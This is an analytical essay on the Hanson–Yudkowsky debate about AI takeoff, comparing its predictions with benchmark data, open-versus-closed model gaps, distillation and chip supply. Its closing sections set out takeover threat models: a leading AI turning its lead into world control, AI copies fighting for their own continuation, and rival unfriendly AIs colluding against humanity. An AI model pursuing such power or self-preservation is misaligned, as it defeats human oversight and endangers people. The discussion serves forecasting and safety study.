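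A few days after defending Cyc, Hanson wrote that the idea of getting human-level intelligence "by just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby was a counterexample. Hanson replied that babies inherit a great deal of information about which patterns to expect, and that parents direct their attention and tell them things. He thought an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", where "content" meant anything in a mind that helps it attend to what matters, not only facts such as the capital of France.

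Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark looks wrong, because today's language models have fairly simple, mathematical designs and their builders do feed them data in bulk. But most of that data is what people have written down over centuries, rather than raw data such as camera footage or sensor readings, and this is the inheritance he said an AI would need. He was wrong mainly about how hard it would be to pass that inheritance on.

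### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and learned from games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself, searching ahead from each position. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network towards those moves, which improved the next round of searching. The program ran on four of Google's specialised chips, reached a superhuman level in three days, and became the strongest version yet.

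In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), a post for MIRI, the institute where he worked, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero had improved on earlier versions by discarding the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. Hanson had expected AI to need many components from many specialised firms, but one laboratory had done this with a simpler design than before. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any of them. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains.

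He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general AI. But he thought anyone who still expected slow progress would have to assume that the wider world contains essential facts AIs can't learn quickly, even though people learn them from each other.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Programmers have had such tools for decades, including methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and they perform some tasks far better than people do. Most real problems still require complicated combinations of these tools, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He therefore thought that finding one more tool was little evidence on whether a final one would suddenly be enough for human-level AI. He judged average progress across all fields to be slow, and estimated that at past rates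 human-level AI might take centuries. His view was roughly the same two years later, when Bergal (2019), of the research group AI Impacts, reported that he put human-level AI at least a century away.

In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a single very large earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. He added that two large AI gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

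Hanson was right that people could learn little about general AI from AlphaGo Zero. The rules of Go are exact, and a program can generate unlimited practice games, which isn't true of most jobs. General models came from the opposite approach of learning from what people had written. Later, developers also had models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is closer to AlphaGo Zero's method, but those models had already learned from text. Hanson's proposed test was better than the earthquake comparison. He said the best evidence would be the actual complexity of broad, capable systems, including artificial ones once they existed.

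### Why tasks might lump together

Hanson returned to the question in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, published on Overcoming Bias in February 2019, after Drexler had proposed that a collection of AI services could have general ability. Hanson had argued that innovations are rarely "lumpy", meaning that progress usually comes from many small improvements rather than a few big ones. He saw Drexler as making a similar claim about tasks, that no single system needs to do very many of them.

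He compared the fear of one huge AI with Marx's prediction that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry. Firms grow large when it is cheaper to make things themselves than to buy them, for example because a part needs close coordination with their main product or because a contract for it is hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars now think Marx was wrong about where an unregulated economy would end up. On this view, an AI system should take on another task only when handing that task to a separate system costs a lot.

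Drexler's critics thought that one general system would often do better than many specialised ones. Rohin Shah argued that in computer vision and language, systems that learned a whole task had beaten systems that engineers had divided into parts. He expected services to come first because they need less computing power, and a single general agent to overtake them later. Another critic argued that if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to merge them. This resembles the toaster argument, but it is about efficiency, so it could hold even if a narrow humanlike skill were possible. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and that much broader ones would need more.

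### The Turing test forecast

In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the 2008 debate, Hanson made a testable forecast. He thought the world's software, taken together, might gradually come to far surpass human intelligence well before any developer bothered to build one program that could pass a Turing test. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

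Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the version of the test in which a judge messages a person and an AI at the same time. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform, and matched them at random as judges and human witnesses. In each of the 1,023 games, the judge had five minutes for both conversations and then decided which was with the person. The AIs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games, the researchers told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

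The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the AI as the human. A judge who guessed at random would pick it half the time.

| AI and instructions | All games | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36 | 28 | 42 |
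| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than chance, so they found it more convincing than the real people. They identified ELIZA easily enough to show that they weren't just guessing. The persona made a large difference, and without it neither model passed reliably.

Most judges didn't test intelligence very hard. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning, including current events, in only 12 percent. Judges did best when they said something strange or tried a trick, such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something any AI should know. Turing thought a judge could ask about almost any field of human activity, but few of these judges made much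 use of that freedom.

Even so, Hanson had the order wrong. By 2025 a single model could pass a standard form of the Turing test, while software as a whole was not yet much smarter than people. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were general models that needed no special module to pose as a person, only a page of instructions. These models also write code and solve mathematics problems, which is stronger evidence for one broad system than passing the test.

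LLaMa-3.1-405B also bears on Hanson's question about complexity. Its 405 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is over a thousand times Yudkowsky's estimate of the size of the human genome. The program that trains and runs such a model is tiny by comparison. So a short design was enough to start from, as Yudkowsky had argued, but the finished system contains a vast amount of learned detail, as Hanson had argued.

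### General models against specialised ones

Specialised medical models mostly do not beat general models at medicine, though they should if fields were as separate as Hanson's picture suggests. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built on clinical cases, OpenAI's general GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 percent and clearly beat the best specialised medical model. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent on questions from real experimental settings, while four models specialised for science averaged 25.0 percent. In *PsychePass* (2026), the top general models ranked above every model built for counselling, though the specialised ones were competitive on empathy.

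Size could explain much of this, because the leading general models are usually much larger than the specialised ones. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9 percent on LiveMedBench, close to the 6.4 percent scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model. Specialising may therefore be an efficient way to use a small model.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Its two main models are from the same family and have eight billion parameters each, but one had extra training on medicine. The medical model did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. Looking inside the models, the researchers found that the extra training had put too much weight on the parts that respond to jargon, without reorganising what the general model knew. This is only one pair of small models in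 one field, so it can't show that specialising always fails.

Some comparisons favour the specialists. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma was better at classifying conditions and recalling clinical knowledge, while general models were better at reasoning over several steps. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), US clinicians who didn't know which system had written each answer rated a specialised clinical tool's answers as more accurate, more useful and easier to check than those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. An earlier evaluation had put general models ahead of the same tool on several measures, and better prompts might have improved the general models' answers. But sourcing and ease of checking also depend on the engineering around a model, and a company that serves only doctors has good reason to improve them.

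The general models are also uneven. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models both on single-field benchmarks and as general agents across search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Most scored 10 to 30 percent lower as general agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 60 percent lower in reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall because of its coding and tool use, while GPT-5 led in search and reasoning. Strengths can be as narrow as a single medical specialty. In the simulated hospital of *CP-Env* (2025), a fairly small general model, Qwen3-30B, reached a diagnosis recall of 0.80 in general surgery, well ahead of models that did better elsewhere.

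This unevenness fits Hanson's view that ability consists of a great many details, and a model can have the details for surgery without those for other departments. It does little to weaken the toaster argument, which implies that an AI with one humanlike skill can learn others, but not that it will be equally good at all of them. Even specialised models support that argument, because developers often make them by training a general model further. MedGemma and the medical model in the jargon study were both made this way.

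Yudkowsky therefore did better on whether general ability would come in one system, but worse on how people would build it. He had pictured a small team with a few deep insights, and in 2008 he suspected that a mind roughly as capable as a person could run on a desktop computer. Developers instead reached broad ability with neural networks, which he had dismissed, and huge amounts of text and computing power. His desktop estimate could still be right for a better design, but that design didn't come first. He has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for.

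In 2008 he had also described a possible AI that performs many tasks well, can't handle AI theory, and improves fairly smoothly through its researchers' work. He thought this unlikely and said that such an AI would count against his view to some degree. The description fits language models up to the early 2020s well, although the newest ones do help with AI research.

Hanson was wrong about Cyc, the Turing test and the need for many specialised modules, but his 2011 prediction about where ability comes from held up much better. He predicted that superintelligent systems would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with general design a minor addition. He also noted that most AI successes had come when hardware got cheap enough for people to use old methods on a larger scale, and neural networks were already an old method in 2011.

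A project with a broad model can't have the whole field to itself if other projects have broad models too. The clinicians compared general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each model could attempt nearly everything the others could.

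## Whether one project's gains stay with it or spread

Several companies now have broad models, but one of them could still pull away if it kept its improvements to itself and each improvement helped it find the next. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that tries to do this. Its toolmakers can use tool A to improve tool B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. The company spends millions repeating this loop. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements secret and uses them only to make its own toolmakers more productive. When it starts competing, its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

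Hanson asked readers what would convince them, as investors, that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. The prize would be so large that such a chance might justify the money. Yudkowsky answered that the firm would have to be doing something on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains, and that farming was too low a standard.

Hanson couldn't recall any small team that had suddenly gained great power through tools that improved each other. The nearest case he knew of was Engelbart's laboratory. Engelbart never suggested that his team could take over the world, but Hanson asked how far it could have gone. He doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because Engelbart already knew in detail what good computer tools would look like.

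Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart couldn't have done what UberTool planned. Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's loop was too weak, partly because his tools helped with only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but the computer doesn't help with the hard part of writing, which is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a tool that he expected to make writers 20 percent more productive would make them only 2 percent more productive. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern tools had made office workers only 10 percent more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50 percent gain would matter little here if it came once and didn't help people make the next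 gain.

The loop was also weak because a small laboratory gets most of the progress it uses from outside. If a firm produces 1 percent of the progress it relies on, making its staff 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5 percent. If it produced half, the same productivity gain would speed up that progress by 25 percent. Yudkowsky compared the first firm to a nuclear pile in which only 1 percent of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. He thought UberTool's prospects would be very different if its tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the thinking that outsiders do.

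### What widens the gap between competitors

Hanson then listed fifteen factors that affect how much better the best firm's product is than its rivals', with products as ordinary as lawnmowers and mobile phones in mind. For AI, the most important factors concern leaks, standards, suppliers and the number of choices that matter.

Leaks narrow the gap between the leading firm and its rivals, because the rivals copy what they can find out about its work. Legal barriers can stop information from spreading, while firms that own shares in each other have a reason to pass it on. Shared standards make leaks more useful, because a firm that builds its products the way a rival does can understand the rival's improvement and use it. Firms that buy from each other also tend to stay more evenly matched, since a winner's suppliers get part of its gains.

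Firms end up further apart when a few design choices decide most of the quality, because a firm that gets those choices right can be far ahead. When quality depends on thousands of small choices, every firm gets some right and some wrong, and the differences tend to even out. Hanson later imagined a project that found twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its AI's effectiveness and so helping it find the next. Together they would make the AI about a million times more effective, which he thought was still nowhere near enough to take over the world. He hadn't seen anything like such a sequence in AI research, only endless variations on a few old designs.

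If the quality of each firm's product is a random draw from the same bell curve, adding competitors tends to shrink the leader's margin over the runner-up, even as the leader gets better. With two firms, the better one leads the other by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. With ten, the best leads the runner-up by only about 0.5, though it is 1.5 above the average firm.

Hanson thought the gap was largest early in the history of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth. Farming and industry produced much smaller gaps, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily, partly through shared standards.

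Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He thought that competitors with very different designs would vary more in quality, and that the gap would widen if a competitor could quickly turn its output into a better version of itself. He also pointed out that many people can use the same design at once, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep other AIs out of them. Hanson said he didn't see why AIs would build on past wins more easily than human toolmakers do.

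### Why an AI's gains might stay inside

Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff partly because he thought AIs would find it hard to use the knowledge and skills other AIs had learned, which he called cognitive content. Suppose that two AIs with identical source code see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so they end up thinking in different internal languages. Because they saw the same apple, they can work out which of their concepts match, and with many such matches they could build a common language. But that takes effort, and much more if engineers built the two AIs differently.

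His evidence was the state of the field in 2008. The author of a chess program could get a database of past games, but couldn't buy a ready-made understanding of chess. It was easier for a new program to learn everything again from examples, and cheaper computing would make that easier still. He thought improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade, because an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could adapt the change for another AI with different code. Some general algorithms might be worth selling, but an AI that could understand and install them would already be able to do AI research. He expected the takeoff to have begun before many AIs had that ability.

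Yudkowsky's other reason was that an AI project might come to make everything it needs. Engelbart's team could improve its software, but it had to buy its chips and electricity from other firms, and its secrets didn't improve those. Yudkowsky's example of how this might change was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things out of individual atoms. If such machines could copy themselves and build solar cells, their owner would hardly need the rest of the economy.

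He didn't think this alone would give one country control. A factory might make 25 percent of its own parts, then 50, 90 and 99 percent, so several countries could get close to full self-copying at about the same time. The first to reach it would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing, and he thought design and debugging would remain slow. He was more worried about a world that already had nanotechnology and then developed ems. If one country's ems became able to do research a day before anyone else's, and ran at 10,000 times human speed, they would do more than a year's work in an hour. If that work made them ten times faster, they would do more than eleven years' work in the next hour.

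Yudkowsky said he didn't really believe in this future, but he used it to argue that races become less stable as competitors take over more of their own supply chain and research. In 2008, a laboratory that found a way to make batteries 50 percent better still needed somebody to manufacture them, and often nothing came of it. If every country could rebuild its equipment at once, the same discovery could cause a military crisis. He allowed that trade might keep competitors close together, because a 50 percent advantage wouldn't build up much if most of each group's research came from outside.

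### Standards and the dream of self-sufficiency

Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start out in a great variety of designs, as early cars did when some ran on steam and others on petrol. Once people use the products, they find out what works better, and popular designs become more popular because others already use them. Companies then compete over small variations. So he wasn't surprised that the systems Yudkowsky had seen at conferences on general AI were incompatible, because visionaries had built them, and companies with customers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can share improvements.

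Hanson answered the argument about supply chains with parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". Autarky means self-sufficiency. He argued that people who think about the future keep imagining small groups that make everything they need, because our ancestors lived in groups like that. Many imagine space colonies that hardly depend on Earth, yet few people want to build self-sufficient colonies in Antarctica or under the sea, which would be easier. Small isolated groups get more capable over time, but small connected groups do too, and they stay far ahead because they can use what the rest of the world makes.

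Hanson thought a local takeoff required an area of technology in which progress depended only on advances in that same area. A small group would have to be able to keep making those advances, and the advances would have to be enough for the group to take over the world.

Yudkowsky gave computing as a counterexample. Sending information costs almost nothing, yet most computers did their hard calculations on their own processors instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing had both had time to adapt to their circumstances, and that nobody knew how those circumstances would change. Computing has since moved towards Hanson's view, as people who use the leading AI models mostly send their requests to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

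Yudkowsky returned to the question in his 2013 report, asking why the leading country doesn't get further and further ahead if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. By contrast, early humans pulled further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to them.

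He then described two extremes. In an extremely local takeoff, the few leading projects keep their research secret, and their designs are too different for them to trade improvements. One project finds a better algorithm and passes the threshold for rapid self-improvement, and a seven-day lead becomes large enough for it to shut down its rivals. In an extremely global takeoff, many similar AIs get most of their improvements from each other. An AI that finds an improvement gains far more by selling it than by keeping it, just as a novelist gains more by selling a book to thousands of readers than by being its only reader.

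Yudkowsky noted that a real takeoff could combine features of a local and an economy-wide one. But he thought that if the gains from self-improvement were large enough, they would produce a single winner whatever the other conditions. In his most extreme example, somebody finds a trick that leads to superintelligence in five seconds. No rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds, and the owner has no reason to sell it. He still leaned towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expected very large gains. But Hanson's argument about standards, and the fact that chess programs had improved faster because programmers shared their algorithms, moved him "significantly" towards taking an economy-wide takeoff seriously.

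### Similar designs and copied answers

Hanson's forecast about standards has held up well. Nearly all leading language models are variants of the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Later refinements have spread too. Chinese companies make heavy use of "mixture of experts" designs, which save computing power by running only the parts of a model relevant to a request, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Models from different companies are now close to interchangeable for customers, and a marketplace called OpenRouter passes developers' requests to hundreds of them.

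Yudkowsky was largely right that AIs wouldn't be able to trade their internal content directly. Engineers still have no practical way to move what one model has learned from its parameters into a model with a different design. But a rival can send a model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method that developers call distillation. The two models don't need the same internal language, because both can read and write ordinary text. Yudkowsky expected something close to this. He thought AI developers would share data and do the learning again, but he didn't foresee that one AI's answers would be such useful data for another.

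Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Less than a week later, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. American developers have treated distillation as a breach of their terms of service, because it isn't clear that copyright protects a model's parameters. The accusations are weak evidence, since the people making them have commercial or political reasons to explain away a rival's success. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* notes that others see K3 as a sign that Chinese companies have stopped simply copying. If they are right, rivals can find many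 of the same improvements themselves, which also makes it hard for one project to get far ahead.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap by comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. For example, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index that combines many tests, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. This lag doesn't show how far GLM-5.2 was from catching the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which already scored 60.

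Other estimates use different tests. An early one from Epoch AI, reported in TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* in November 2024, used benchmarks such as mathematics and general knowledge questions. Epoch AI later compared models on its own capabilities index, and its *Open-weight models* also lists results on hacking and on a test about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The British government's AI Security Institute used 70 separate hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks. One simulation was a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

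In a report, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The research engineer Sebastian Raschka measures every model on one fixed early version of an index, so that changes to the tests don't distort the comparison. His results are taken here from a summary in *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics.

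| Estimate | What the models did | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 (TIME) | Technical benchmarks | About a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 (The Decoder) | Separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 (The Decoder) | Simulated networks | About 7 months |
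| Mozilla, September 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 (Head Topics) | Fixed general index | 2 to 6 months |

The table doesn't show a single trend because the tests differ. The AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking had shrunk from between six and ten months for most of 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap grew slightly. Mozilla also measured the gap in percentage points and found that closed models' lead fell from 8 points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The lead then grew to 3.3 points as closed models got better at reasoning, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.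 Followers have stayed within a few months to a year of the leaders, but they haven't steadily closed the gap.

A model's ranking can vary widely between tests. Kimi K3 took first place on a widely followed coding leaderboard within hours of its release, but tenth on an index of practical, multi-step work. Results from the simulated networks also suggest that open-weight models are further behind on long tasks. The AI Security Institute treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations. It also couldn't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or just failed to keep to a plan.

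Epoch AI's scores for individual models are quite uncertain, which its averages don't show. The best open-weight model in its May 2026 table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week as K2.6, scored 158.2, with a range of about 155 to 166. The average gap between open-weight and closed models was 8 points. Cunningham and colleagues took a tripling of computing power to be worth about 7 points, so an 8-point gap corresponds to about 3.5 times as much computing power. That is a real advantage, but far smaller than the millionfold gain that Hanson thought would still not be enough.

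Open weights also spread a model's ability less widely than the name suggests. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes for running the model uses at least 64 AI chips. On one index, the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points behind the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. So Moonshot's release of K3's parameters is mainly useful to other companies with a lot of hardware. Those companies can then take some of the developer's profits. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for one of its open models, while another provider offered the same model for $0.18.

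### How long a leader stays in front

Open-weight models show how quickly gains spread to anyone who can run them, but a leader's closest rivals are other companies with closed models. GPT-4 was at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top since then was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

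The count is of models, so it may rise when a company replaces its own leading model, and the lead may pass between companies less often than the number suggests. But Epoch AI's table does show the lead changing companies. Google took it with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI passed Google in December by less than a point. Google was ahead again in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI in March. These margins are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it's often unclear which company was ahead.

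Hanson's factors would lead us to expect this when several well-funded companies build similar products. It's also some evidence against the view that a few design choices decide everything. If one company had found a decisive insight in 2024 or 2025 and kept it to itself, its models should have stayed ahead for longer than seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 perhaps came closest, because it helped start the shift to models that reason at length before they answer, but its lead lasted about a third as long as GPT-4's.

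### Chips and other supplies

No leading AI company is close to making everything it needs. Most of them buy their chips from Nvidia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes those chips and the ones Google designs for itself. AI companies also must buy electricity or the equipment to generate it. An AI company that improves its models in secret can't directly improve the chip factories it depends on, so in Yudkowsky's terms, its loop doesn't include them.

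Hanson expected firms that depend on each other to stay closer together, and Nvidia's behaviour fits this. It sells to many competing developers and gains when there are more of them. It also publishes its own open-weight Nemotron models, which help sell its hardware. When the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised an open letter against restrictions on open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed it, including OpenAI and Google.

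But a supplier that everyone needs can also widen the gap if a government can control who it sells to. American restrictions on advanced chips make it hard for Chinese companies to get enough computing power. The companies have responded partly by making their models more efficient, and some of those gains have reached American customers through open-weight models. We can't tell how small the gap would be without the restrictions, so the measured gap isn't a reliable measure of how quickly knowledge spreads.

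Hanson also didn't discuss a limit to his point about suppliers. A developer that buys chips from the same company as everyone else can't improve its chips in secret, but it can still use the chips it has to improve its software, where Yudkowsky expected the fastest feedback loop.

### What the leaders keep back

All of these gaps are measured from release dates, but companies use their models before they release them. Suppose a company starts using a new model for its own research in January and releases it in April. A rival that releases an equally good model in August is four months behind by release date. If the rival also used its model internally for three months, the gap is still four months, but if it released the model as soon as it was ready, the gap is seven months. Release dates therefore understate the gap if leaders hold models back for longer than followers do, and we can't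 tell from the dates whether they do. Some systems are also left out of the comparison. Epoch AI's table for May 2026, for example, lists AI Co-Mathematician, an unreleased Google DeepMind system, without a score.

Companies that publish open-weight models also delay releasing them. Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1. RedMonk found that such delays have generally grown and that the reasons for them have shifted from safety checks to business. Judging a company's progress by the date it publishes a model's parameters can therefore make its engineers look further behind than they are.

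Some companies are also becoming less open. Meta gave away its Llama models but has kept its newer Muse Spark closed, and Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor. Alibaba lets anyone use a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max freely but restricts commercial use of the full version. Companies often publish models to sell something else, such as cloud services or hardware, and the Chinese government supports several open-weight developers as part of its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. If these reasons to publish weakened, the gap between open-weight and closed models could grow quickly, though the leading companies might stay close to each other.

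Developers and governments also restrict the strongest abilities of models that people can otherwise use. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, it asked the leading closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a version of Z.ai's GLM instead. The American government has also been unpredictable about who may use Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and according to Hindustan Times this has pushed customers towards Chinese models. These limits probably make copying harder too, because a rival can't train on answers that it can't get. But they also drive customers away from the leaders, and a company that needs revenue to buy chips can't keep everything to itself as UberTool planned to.

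In a 2008 comment, Yudkowsky described three kinds of field. In the first, progress is so smooth that nobody pulls far ahead even if nobody shares. In the second, one competitor can get far ahead only if the rest can't share its progress. In the third, one competitor can get far ahead even when everyone tries to share. He thought that nanotechnology was probably the second kind and that AI was the third. So far, AI doesn't look like the third kind. Companies sell access to their models, publish some of their research, lose staff to each other and stay within months of one another. This fits either of the other two kinds. We can't yet tell which, because no leading company has stopped selling its models.

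The same delay could also leave followers further behind if progress became much faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model that is 4.4 months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. If the length doubled every month, the leader's tasks would be about 21 times as long for the same delay. Followers would then have to copy much faster to keep the gap in task length from growing. Better AI would help them do this, because an AI that can do research for the leader can also help a follower work out what the leader did. But part of the delay comes from waiting for the leader to release something, and better AI doesn't shorten that wait.

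## Whether a lead would become lasting control

A company that stayed four months ahead of its rivals for years would probably get very rich, but it could not make others obey it. The case for a local takeoff also requires the leader to gain lasting power over everyone else. In Bostrom's terms, its lead must become a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination, which it must then use to form a singleton.

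### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. The agency can also control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. Bostrom took the term from set theory, where it means a set with only one member.

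A world government could qualify, whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship. The United Nations doesn't, since it can't tax people or overrule its strongest members. A world government would also fall short if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

It is harder to say whether a binding treaty among states would count as a singleton. Bostrom thought a singleton could arise from a moral code that enforces itself. Its followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders, so once enough people follow it, the rest have a reason to join. But the code would have to be detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. A treaty that banned training superintelligent AI would leave taxes, borders and most other matters to the states that signed it, so it would not be a singleton even if every state obeyed it.

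A single AI has lasting control only if nothing else can threaten its existence or block its plans. An AI smarter than any person would not have such control if an army could switch it off. An AI that does have it need not run people's lives. Bostrom imagined one that people hardly notice because it only enforces a few background conditions, such as security, while they pursue their own conflicting goals.

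Many copies of one AI could also form a singleton without any central program. Bostrom's broad sense of agency includes individuals or cultures that come to share the same basic values, and a million copies that all want the same state of the world would seem to fit. But if each copy wants itself to keep running, the copies have a reason to fight over the same chips, even though their goals are worded identically. Distance also makes coordination harder. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, cites a theorem about distributed computing which implies that when the links between copies fail, the copies can't all keep responding and also stay consistent with one another. They can often wait for the links to be repaired, though waiting is a disadvantage in a fight.

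AIs from rival developers could end up ruling together. In a comment on *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky told Hanson that many unfriendly AI projects might develop at a similar pace, trade, reach a compromise and take off together at humanity's expense. An economy-wide takeoff could therefore end in a singleton, while a local takeoff could end without one if the winner chose not to rule.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. That trend is evidence about the very long run, and it gives no particular reason to expect an AI project to cause a singleton.

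### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an intelligence explosion would encourage "a winner-take-all dynamic". Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, goes through much of the argument and objects to each step. With Bostrom's point about timing added, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The takeoff is short compared with the leader's head start, so the leader finishes it before anyone else gets far.
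2. The leader keeps its head start. Large human organisations waste effort because their members pursue their own interests, and disloyal staff leak secrets. An AI whose parts all share its goals would have neither problem, and a rival that learned of a better method would still need time to switch to it.
3. At some point the gap becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The leader uses the advantage to form a singleton. Human leaders often hold back because more power matters less to them once they have enough, because they are unsure of the outcome, or because they can't get their own side to act together. Bostrom thought these restraints would be weaker in an AI.

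Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He compared the gaps between projects with the gaps between countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets, which were years or decades. If those are the right comparisons, a takeoff of a few weeks would nearly always involve only one project.

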